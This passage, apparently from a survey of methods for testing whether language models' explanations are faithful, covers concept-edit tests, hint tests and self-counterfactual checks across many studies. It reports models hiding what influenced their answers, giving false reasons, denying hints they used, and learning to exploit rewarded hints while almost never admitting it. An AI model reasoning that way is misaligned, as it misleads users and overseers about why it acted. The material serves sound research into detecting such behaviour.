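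$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \text{corr}\big(\text{CE}(x, \cdot),\, \text{EE}(x, \cdot)\big).$$

The researchers changed only gender in the nurse example, so the effects of age and skills below are invented, and the effect of gender is rounded.

| Concept | CE | EE |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.40 | 0 |
| Age | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Skills | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The average effect is 0.183 and the average citation rate is 0.503. Multiplying each concept's deviations from these averages and adding the products gives −0.159, so

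$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{-0.159}{\sqrt{0.0717 \times 0.394}} \approx -0.95,$$

where the terms under the root are the sums of the squared deviations. The explanations cite the two facts that hardly matter and omit the one that does. Unlike CCT, which uses words that the tester adds, this score uses facts already in the question, so a reader can see which of them the explanations overstate or leave out.

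### From one question to a dataset

The full method has five steps:

1. An auxiliary model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in each question with their current values and plausible alternatives. It also assigns each concept to a category, such as identity or behaviour.
2. The auxiliary model rewrites the question once for each change, either replacing a value or removing the information.
3. The model under test answers every version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
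4. The auxiliary model reads the explanations and judges which concepts they credit.
5. Two statistical models estimate the effects and the correlations.

Unlike a word search, the judge in step 4 can recognise a paraphrase. Its instructions also require it to distinguish concepts that an explanation presents as reasons from those it only mentions, so "gender is irrelevant here" does not count as citing gender as a reason.

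On the social-bias task, each model gave 14,900 answers for 30 questions, but 50 answers per version of a question is a small sample. If a model answers "undetermined" all 50 times and then picks a person once after an edit, the KL divergence calculated from the raw counts is infinite, because the formula divides by an observed frequency of zero. Smaller chance differences also inflate the estimate, because the divergence is never negative and so they cannot cancel out.

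Matton and colleagues deal with this through a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects together and lets related concepts inform each other. For each possible answer $y$, compared with a baseline answer $y_b$, it assumes

$$\ln\frac{P(y \mid I)}{P(y_b \mid I)} = \alpha_y + \beta_y I, \qquad \beta_y \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_K).$$

$I$ is 1 for the edited question and 0 for the original, so $\beta_y$ is the effect of the edit. All concepts in category $K$ share the spread $\sigma_K$. If changes of location rarely matter in the dataset, $\sigma_K$ is small for that category, so the model shrinks a chance difference in one question towards zero. The average of $\beta_y$ is zero because a gender swap may favour the first person in one question and the second in another.

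A second hierarchical model estimates the correlations. Most questions have fewer than ten concepts, and some have three, too few for a reliable correlation. The researchers therefore rescale CE and EE within each question, so that the slope of EE on CE equals the correlation, and estimate all the slopes jointly around a shared average, which is the dataset's score. A single correlation across all concepts from all questions could be positive even if explanations ranked the concepts wrongly within each question, because some questions could have larger effects and more citations throughout.

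Pooling makes a single question's score depend partly on the other questions. The correlation also doesn't reflect the overall size of the effects. One question asks who is productive, a wheelchair user typing on a laptop or a jogger writing in a notebook. No edit moved GPT-4o's answers by more than 0.03, but its explanations always cited what the two people were doing. GPT-4o still scored 0.80 on that question, so readers need to check the effect sizes before relying on a high score.

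### Hidden bias and hidden caution

The social-bias task uses BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), whose questions describe two people and ask something the text usually doesn't answer. The version in this experiment adds weak evidence about each person, which a model could cite to justify a biased choice. The medical task uses MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Matton and colleagues sampled 30 questions from each dataset.

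| Model | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The less capable models score higher, but the ranking is uncertain. On social bias, the 90% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian et al., 2026) applies the method to newer models on 100 BBQ questions. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.78, Qwen3.5-27B 0.73 and Gemma-4-12B 0.62, all with wide intervals. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Luo and colleagues reworded the questions and replaced the KL divergence with total variation distance.

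As a check, Matton and colleagues looked at five BBQ questions with fairly clear answers, such as who stayed in the car when one person "stayed in the driver's seat". GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored 0.95 on these.

The researchers found two kinds of omission in the models' explanations of their answers to ambiguous questions. In an example of one kind, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, and the question is which of them is "generally incompetent". All three models almost always answered "undetermined", and the GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help with measurements. The question was no less ambiguous, so ambiguity cannot fully explain why the models first declined to choose. The researchers attribute this to safety training,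 which teaches models to avoid judgements about social groups. Wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but the model's explanations never cited it.

Another question asks whether a Black man fidgeting with his pockets or a White woman asking about prices was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o chose the person asking about prices 8% of the time, but 95% of the time when race and gender were removed. Swapping the identities, so that a Black man was asking about prices, more than tripled the original 8%. Removing the identities thus revealed hidden caution, while swapping them in the same question revealed hidden bias. Claude's explanations erred the other way, citing the social identities as a reason for declining to choose in 54% of runs, although Claude declined just as often without that information.

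A model's overall score does not distinguish these faults. Hidden caution was more common in GPT-4o and hidden bias in GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 scored higher, even though many users would consider hidden bias the worse problem. Asking the models to avoid stereotypes did not help. GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.75 to 0.61 because it answered "undetermined" more often and people's behaviour influenced its answers less, while its explanations still cited behaviour.

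In one medical question, a young woman with anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice, and the model must choose a long-term treatment. Removing the statement that she was "alert and oriented" changed Claude's preferred answer from cognitive-behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric care. That change may be medically reasonable, but Claude's explanations never cited her mental state (CE 0.32). They always cited her vital signs, which had a smaller effect (CE 0.07), so they would have misled a doctor about which of the two influenced the answer more.

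### Unmentioned influences on hiring and lending

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used concept-level edits to search for biases without choosing them in advance. A language model reads 30 job applications, loan files or university applications and proposes concepts that might affect a decision. It then writes two versions of each file, one with more of the concept and one with less. A concept counts as an "unverbalized bias" if the decisions that flip between versions favor one version more often than chance would explain, and if the reasoning cites the concept in no more than 30% of those flips. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

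The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In hiring, five favoured women without saying so, and five favoured candidates whose names or other details suggested they were Black. Most of these effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) had already found both biases using counterfactual résumés, with effects of 6 to 12 points. The automated search also found influences few people would have thought to test. For example, both Gemma 3 models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

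Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan file and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the first and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the second. Across 2,500 files, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The model answered each version only once, so any single flip could be due to chance. Chance flips may also lower the citation rate, since religion didn't cause them.

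Arcuschin and colleagues tested the search by instructing Gemma 3 27B to follow particular biases. The search found 85% of the biases the model was told to hide and correctly excluded all of those it stated openly. But they count a concept as cited even when the model dismisses it as "not a factor". Grok 4.1 Fast often noted demographic details and called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail did affect the decision, the explanation would be false, but the search would not report it. Under Matton and colleagues' rules, the same explanation would get no credit.

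*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes a more recent counterpart to the nurse example. GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. But hidden social bias was not the main problem across the study. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race or age did not.

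Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it omits a fact that influenced the answer, and unsound if it credits a fact that did not. For Qwen3.5-27B on BBQ, they counted 12 hidden concepts (influential but omitted) and 25 unsound ones. To reduce the hidden concepts, they deleted every fact that the explanation didn't credit and asked the question again, which halved the count to 6. This method changes the answer to fit the explanation, so it depends on the model crediting the same facts each time. Qwen3.5-9B did not, and its count of hidden concepts did not fall.

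### Whether an edit changes one fact and nothing else

All these methods assume that an editor can change one concept without changing the others. Matton and colleagues inspected 50 edited questions from each task and found errors in 6% of the social-bias edits and 10% of the medical edits. In the question about drugs, GPT-4o had changed gender along with race. Luo and colleagues' auxiliary model often confused the two people in a question until the researchers renamed them Person 1 and Person 2. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to check for unintended changes, and the model rejected 42% of the proposed concepts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that Matton's method produced medically inconsistent patients when applied to breast cancer records.

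Even a clean deletion can fail to show a fact's effect if the model can infer the missing fact. Deleting the word "anorexic" from the cheerleader's case barely changed any model's answers, although all their explanations cited her eating disorder. The case still said that she refused meals and called herself fat, so the models could probably infer the diagnosis. Those citations nevertheless lower the explanations' scores. The medical experiment used only deletions, so this problem may partly explain its low scores.

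The same problem affects *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, by Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026). They asked six models to name the key factors in 150 MedQA questions, then deleted each factor in turn and checked whether the answer changed. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. They suggest that correct answers often come from shortcuts, because deletions changed correct answers less often than wrong ones (21% against 40%). But a correct diagnosis supported by several findings should stay the same when one is removed. Their test also counts any change of answer as an effect of the deletion. On the questions where one model, MedGemma, was least consistent from run to run, the answer changed for 90% of the factors it cited, which suggests that much of the measured effect was ordinary variation.

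Researchers must also choose which facts an edit should leave unchanged. In a real labour market, gender can affect a person's education and work history, so a realistic change of gender might alter the rest of the CV. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) used explicit causal models that carry such changes through to generate CVs and other texts. Effects estimated from language models' edits had an average error of 0.55, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for the best method of matching each text with a similar existing one. Matton and colleagues hold the other facts fixed because they expect an explanation to name what influenced the answer directly. That is reasonable for testing explanations, but it does not show how a model would treat men and women whose careers differ.

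Finally, changing one concept at a time misses facts that matter only in combination, as with the two overlapping rules for refusing a loan. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* makes this objection and compares real cases that differ in up to two features. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several related concepts together, but the number of answers needed rises quickly. The cheerleader's case has nine concepts, so at 50 answers per version, deleting each concept separately takes 450 answers, and deleting every pair would take another 1,800.

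## Planting hints and checking whether the explanation admits them

In a hint test, the tester adds a cue that points to one answer option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the tester checks whether its explanation, usually a chain of thought, gives the professor's opinion as a reason. The tester knows in advance which answer the cue favors, whereas someone who edits a loan file has to find out which facts matter.

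Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, give the example of a question asking which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a cue, the model correctly answers "Mississippian". When the prompt says a professor favours "Hohokam", the model switches to that answer. In one response, it writes that Mississippian seems the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it simply asserts that the Hohokam were the mound builders.

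The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question after writing a chain of thought.
2. The tester adds a cue that points to an option the model did not choose, and asks again.
3. The tester keeps the case only if the model switches to the cued option.
4. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the new chain of thought acknowledges the cue.

If $S$ is the set of cases kept in step 3, and $K_i$ is 1 when the chain of thought in case $i$ acknowledges the cue and 0 otherwise, the score is

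$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} K_i.$$

This test counts only changes to the cued option, whereas the Counterfactual Test counts any change of answer, so chance is a less likely cause here, though still a possible one. Chua and Evans found that models changed 1–5% of their answers for unrelated reasons, while the cues changed reasoning models' answers on about 10–30% of questions. If 5% of answers changed by chance and spread evenly over three other options, about 1.7% would land on the cued one. For a cue that moved only 10% of answers, that would be about one in six of the counted cases, and in those the cue would have had no influence for the explanation to admit.

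Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the right answers, to questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Models of that time, such as GPT-3.5, followed the cues and argued for the cued answers without mentioning the cues.

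### Reasoning models

Chua and Evans asked whether reasoning models are better at acknowledging cues. Developers train these models to write long chains of thought, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewards correct final answers. The study used seven types of cue and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table gives acknowledgement rates for four of the cue types.

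| Cue | QwQ-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

For the black-square cue, the prompt began with easy questions that had a square beside each right answer, so the model could pick up the pattern. When the cue was a user's follow-up, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model of either type acknowledged its effect.

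The gap may come from training. Developers of non-reasoning models often used a reward model, a program that scores the whole response, including the reasoning. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a reward model to score pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question. Excluding ties, the response that did not acknowledge the cue scored higher in 63–71% of pairs. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was not used to train any of the models in the study. Asking the non-reasoning models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning made no significant difference.

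Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found lower rates in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Across six types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had an effect, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. They also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

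*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this work to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The models answered 300 MMLU questions and the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong option. On average, a hint moved between 20% of a model's answers (MiniMax-M2.5) and 45% (Qwen3.5-27B). As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

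Model size explained little of this. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B have the same number of parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the shortest chains of thought and had the second-highest rate.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the hints in the newer study were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judges applied different standards. The last of these can be tested by scoring the same text in several ways, as Young (2026) did in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. This study covers all 10,276 cases in which one of the five text hints moved an answer, and compares three classifiers:

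- A search for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- The same search, followed by a majority vote of three language models on the cases it missed, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The overall figures hide much larger differences between hints.

| Hint | Cases | Search plus vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
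|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without authorization | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor hint, the two methods agreed on 56.5% of cases, which is barely more than chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

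$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two methods gave their verdicts independently at the same overall rates. Since one method found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and the other in 53.9%, $p_e$ is about 0.537, so

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.565 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.06.$$

Claude and the search plus vote disagreed in 885 cases. In 883 of them only the search plus vote found an acknowledgement, and in the other 2 only Claude did.

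In a typical dispute, a response mentions that the professor chose B, then claims to have reached B independently by working through the chemistry. The search counts this as an acknowledgement because the professor is mentioned, but Claude does not, because the response presents the professor's opinion as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible. But the model chose a different answer when the prompt didn't mention a professor, so its claim to have reached B by its own analysis is probably false, and the stricter reading is better for testing faithfulness. Claude was not always stricter than the search. It counted the phrase "expected format" as a reference to the metadata, which seems generous.

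The choice of classifier also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the search plus vote, at 98.9%, and seventh under Claude, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation was 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90, which makes it hard to accept *Lie to Me*'s description of the rankings as stable. That paper also concludes that models are least open about social pressure, meaning the professor's opinion and their own earlier answer, but under the search plus vote they acknowledge the professor's opinion more than any other hint.

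A judge can also be inaccurate. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used the open model gpt-oss-20b as the judge. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These figures imply that about 16% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right about 84% of the time.

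### Whether leaving out the hint makes an explanation false

A model may fail to mention a cue because it cannot detect that the cue influenced its answer, or because it is concealing that influence. Either way, a reader relying on the explanation doesn't learn about the cue. The difference matters to someone worried about deception, but the acknowledgement rate cannot distinguish the two cases.

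Ignorance is a less likely explanation for leaving the hint out of the answer when the model mentions it in its reasoning. Using a keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses that users read. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, which goes further than the evidence. A short final response leaves out most of the reasoning, and a keyword search can't show whether the model treated the hint as a reason. Still, users who saw only the final response usually wouldn't learn about the hint.

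Zaman and Srivastava object that an omission may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful, since any explanation leaves things out. To test this, they sampled 128 responses per question and calculated faithful@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses acknowledges the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, $c$ is the number of those that acknowledge the hint, and the average runs over questions. For Google's Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, the score approached 0.9 at $k = 16$. For metadata and black squares it hardly rose in the small models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the models could report the professor's influence but often left it out for lack of space.

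The rise is weak evidence, because the score can never fall as $k$ grows. A model that acknowledged the hint in a random 13% of its responses would score $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$ at $k = 16$. But a user normally reads only one response, which would not mention the professor 87% of the time. The contrast between hints is more informative, but it could just mean that the models almost never mention metadata or squares.

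They also tested whether the reasoning affects the answer. They took chains of thought that a model had written under the professor's influence without mentioning the professor, and placed them after the original question, with no hint. The probability of the hinted answer rose, so the text carried some of the hint's influence and was not merely a justification after the fact. This supports causal faithfulness but does not show explanatory faithfulness, because an argument for Hohokam can sway the answer without stating why the model argued for Hohokam.

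In the mound-builder example, the model also did more than abbreviate its explanation. It credited the mounds to the Mississippians when the prompt left out the professor's opinion, and to the Hohokam when the prompt included it. The reason it gave for the Hohokam is false and appeared only with that opinion. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which reasoning models even wrote that they saw no hints in a question and then used them. These denials are false statements, so they can't be excused as abbreviation.

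### Counting only the answers that moved

Since the rate covers only switched answers, a model that always wrote "I followed the hint" would score 100%, even if it usually ignored hints. phi-CCT avoids this by including insertions that had no effect. Chua and Evans addressed it in two ways. Their judge accepted an acknowledgement only if the response described the cue as changing the answer. They also calculated precision, the share of acknowledgements that came from real switches, and combined it with the acknowledgement rate, which they call recall, in the F1 score:

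$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The reasoning models still beat the others. They also beat random acknowledgement for every cue except the inserted answer and "Are you sure?".

Filtering also leaves a different set of cases for each model. In Young's data, Qwen3.5-27B contributed 1,308 switched answers and MiniMax-M2.5 only 554. A model that rarely switches its answer is judged on the few cases where it did, and these may involve unusually hard questions or persuasive hints.

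Wrong hints give clearer evidence than correct ones that a model used the hint, because a model that switches to the correct answer may have solved the problem on the second attempt. *CRoS* (October 2026), a paper on training models to reason faithfully, therefore uses only questions that a model answers correctly without help, and adds hints that point to wrong answers. Its questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested closed models on medical questions with both kinds of hint. With correct hints, accuracy was close to 100%, which leaves it unclear how much the models relied on them. With wrong hints, Claude gave the hinted answer 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of the wrong-hint cases, and the other two almost never did.

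### The vanishing signal

A hint test can measure faithfulness only if the model follows some of the hints. Suppose a model follows a wrong hint on only 10 of 500 questions and acknowledges the hint in 5 of those 10 cases. Its acknowledgment rate is 50%, but the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 76%. If another model follows no hints, there is no rate to calculate. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the vanishing signal problem and proposes Normalized Simulatability Gain as a remedy, which measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers.

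In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". It explained that its best earlier tests, like those of Chen and colleagues, relied on subtle misbehaviour that it no longer regularly saw in recent models.

That overstates how much the signal has faded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still switches to hinted answers, often when the hint is correct and less often when it is wrong, and the open-weight models in Young's study followed wrong hints often enough to yield thousands of cases. Harder questions and hints that still work, such as leaked grading code, can keep the test usable for a while. A newer obstacle is that many closed models show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning, which may omit a hint that the full reasoning mentions.

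Without a dedicated test, Anthropic relied on reading transcripts. Its reviewers looked through a significant part of the data from late in Sonnet 4.5's training and found no reasoning that was clearly misleading about what the model did next, so Anthropic expected the reasoning to be faithful enough to be useful for safety. In May 2026, it similarly described the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". Such a review can catch a model that writes one plan and carries out another, but it would miss the mound-builder error, in which a model argues for Hohokam and then answers "Hohokam", because the answer matches the reasoning.

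## Testing the model against its own explanation

A hint test needs a hint that changes the model's answer, and a tester who edits a loan file has to guess which facts matter. Another family of tests uses the model's explanation to choose the next input. If a model refuses a loan "because income is too low", the tester can ask it what income would have been enough, put that figure into the file and submit it again. By naming the figure, the model has predicted that it would approve the loan at that income, and the tester can check whether it does.

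### Rebuilding the question from the stated reasons

Atanasova and colleagues proposed an Input Reconstruction Test alongside their test with inserted words. The reconstruction test assumes that the reasons in a faithful explanation are enough to produce the same answer. A program turns the reasons into a new question, and the explanation fails if the model's answer differs from its answer to the original question.

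For e-SNLI, the program looks for templates such as "X is the same as Y". These are common in the dataset's human explanations, and models trained on those explanations learn to use them. The program takes X as the new first sentence and Y as the new second sentence, provided that each has a subject and a verb. In one example, the first sentence describes people talking outside a building, and the second says they are having a chat before going into the work building. T5-base answered "neutral" and explained: "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." But when given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as the new pair, the model answered "entailment". Its original answer was more likely "neutral" because the first sentence doesn't say where the people are going, which the explanation doesn't mention.

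For ComVE, the program replaces the sensible statement in each pair with the explanation and keeps the nonsensical one. If the model says that John cannot put an elephant into a fridge because elephants are bigger than fridges, the new pair is "Elephants are bigger than fridges" and "John put an elephant into the fridge". The model should still pick the second as nonsensical. Atanasova and colleagues found no workable rule for CoS-E.

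| Dataset | Questions the program could rebuild | Answer changed, share of rebuilt questions | Answer changed, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 39–45% | 17–24% | 8–10% |
| ComVE | 100% | 23–40% | 23–40% |

The ranges cover the same four versions of T5-base as before. Using separate networks to answer and to explain lowered the failure rate on ComVE but raised it slightly on e-SNLI.

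Passing this test is weak evidence. An e-SNLI explanation of the form "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]" restates the original question, so it passes without identifying a reason, much as copying the question passes the Counterfactual Test. On ComVE, almost any sensible sentence could pass. For example, "Fridges are often white" seems more reasonable than putting an elephant in a fridge, but it doesn't explain why the elephant statement is unreasonable.

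### Having the model remove its own reasons

Templates don't work for the varied prose of modern chat models. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, therefore asked models for explanations in forms that a program can use directly. They used three checks:

| Check | What the model produces | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Important words | A list of words without which nobody could answer; a program then blanks them out | The model answers "unknown" |
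| Redaction | A copy of the text in which the model has blanked out the important words itself | The model answers "unknown" |
| Counterfactual | An edited text that should get the opposite answer, or another specified one | The model gives that answer |

In one example of a counterfactual, Llama 2 70B rejects a candidate for a senior software job. When asked for a minimal edit to the CV that would change its answer, the model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. The tester submits the edited CV and the model accepts the candidate, so the degree did affect its answer.

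The second answer has to come from a new conversation with no record of the first. Otherwise the expected answer is in the model's context, and the model may simply repeat it.

Madsen and colleagues tested two sizes each of Llama 2 and Falcon, plus Mistral 7B, on four tasks. These were judging film reviews (IMDB), deciding whether a paragraph supports a statement (RTE), and answering questions about short stories (MCTest) and about simple artificial ones (bAbI-1). No model was reliable throughout:

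- Counterfactuals from Llama 2 and Mistral worked consistently only on film reviews. Falcon's never worked well.
- Llama 2 70B named the important words reliably only on RTE and bAbI-1. On film reviews, the much smaller Mistral 7B did far better than any other model.
- Redaction gave results similar to the word lists, but Falcon 40B did much better than the other models on film reviews and MCTest.

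The best form of explanation for film reviews was the counterfactual for Llama 2, the word list for Mistral and redaction for Falcon 40B. Rewording the prompts made little difference for Llama 2 70B, the only model the researchers tested with all the variations. These models are now old, but the results show that passing one check on one task is poor evidence that a model will pass another.

The score also does not penalize a model for listing too many words as important. One RTE paragraph reports that Microsoft raised the storage allowance of its Hotmail service to 250MB, as rivals had done. Llama 2 70B listed "Hotmail" and "250MB" among the important words, but also "Google", "Yahoo" and "Lycos". It answered "unknown" with all of these words blanked out, so it passed, although the rivals' names have no bearing on whether Hotmail's allowance went up. A model could pass every time by blanking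 out the whole text, which Madsen and colleagues acknowledge but did not see happen.

The blanks themselves may also prompt the answer "unknown", since the instructions warn that words may be missing and offer "unknown" as an option. Madsen and colleagues argue that blanking does not distort the results, because the word lists and the model's own redactions scored alike, but both versions contain the same blanks. Blanking out an equal number of random words would be a better control. If the model answered "unknown" just as often, the tester would have learned nothing from the words it chose.

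A failure can also have an innocent cause. A hostile film review may contain twenty negative phrases, so removing the five that a model names as most important still leaves fifteen. The model is wrong that nobody could judge the review without those five, but they may well have influenced its answer most. This may partly explain why bAbI-1, where only a person and a place matter, was easier for Llama 2 70B.

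Finally, Madsen and colleagues discarded every question that the model answered wrongly. They based the target label for each counterfactual on the correct label rather than the model's answer, so a model that had classified a positive review as negative could meet the target of "negative" without changing a word. The filter prevents this, but it also excludes wrong answers, where a user most needs to know the model's real reason.

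### Small changes and changes that work

A counterfactual can also pass the test without showing which parts of the text mattered to the model. In one case, a reviewer calls a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly awful, complaining that it seems to be set in America and that Kelly has an Irish accent. Llama 2 70B was told to make as few edits as possible, but it rewrote almost every sentence, turning the review into a glowing recommendation of a "must-see" film. The explanation passed because the new review was positive, but it doesn't show whether the accent, the setting or the word "awful" made the model call the original negative.

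Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran the counterfactual check on seven open models and six datasets. They measured validity, the share of edited inputs to which the model gives the intended answer. On single sentences from film reviews, six of the models reached 84–99%, but their edits were large, at 42–76% of the sentence's length. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, validity was 0–13%.

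In one of these problems, a box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans. Someone triples the weight with brownies, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans and then doubles the total, which gives 16 pounds. The researchers told Llama 3 70B to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and in a fresh session it answered 26. The right change was to 3.5 pounds, since

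$$(3.5 \times 3 + 2) \times 2 = 25.$$

Finding that number means working the problem backwards, so the low scores on GSM8K may reflect weak arithmetic more than a lack of self-knowledge.

Validity also depended on whether the model answered in a fresh session. When the researchers left the earlier conversation in place, validity on GSM8K rose to 17–86%, and for one Mistral model it rose from 0% to 86%. The conversation contained the target number, so the models could repeat it without solving the revised problem. On other tasks, the earlier conversation sometimes lowered validity. For Llama 3.3 70B, validity fell from 90% to 77% on decisions about loans and medical treatment.

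To judge whether an edit is larger than necessary, a tester has to know the smallest edit that would have changed the model's answer. In free text, there are too many possible edits to check them all. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using inputs with only two to four features, such as a person's age and education, and asking the model about every combination. Each dataset had between 1,600 and 1,936 combinations, and the model had to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million or whether a patient had heart disease. They could then find the nearest input that got the opposite answer.

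For an input $x$ and the model's edited version $x'$, the excess distance is

$$\text{ED} = d(x, x') - d(x, x^*),$$

where $x^*$ is the nearest input with the opposite answer. The distance $d$ scales each feature's change by that feature's range and averages over the features, so it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a bank's model approves loans from an income of 30,000, incomes in the data span 100,000, and income is the only feature. An applicant earns 24,000. If the model says it would have approved the loan at 60,000, that is true, but the excess distance is 0.36 − 0.06 = 0.30. If it says 25,000, the change is small but the statement is false.

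Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3. They first asked for any change that would flip the answer, and then, separately, for the smallest such change.

| | Any change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Average validity on the income data | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Model found the nearest flipping input, average over all data | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| o3's validity | 100% | about 40% |
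| o3's excess distance (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

When free to make any change, the models often made extreme ones. To get a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the data 46% of the time, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. It correctly predicted that it would value this house above $1.5 million, but anyone could have predicted that without knowing the point at which o3's answer changes. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed the input too little to alter their answer. The low excess distances in the right-hand column cover only the successful edits, and such small edits succeed mainly when the original input was already close to the point where the answer changes.

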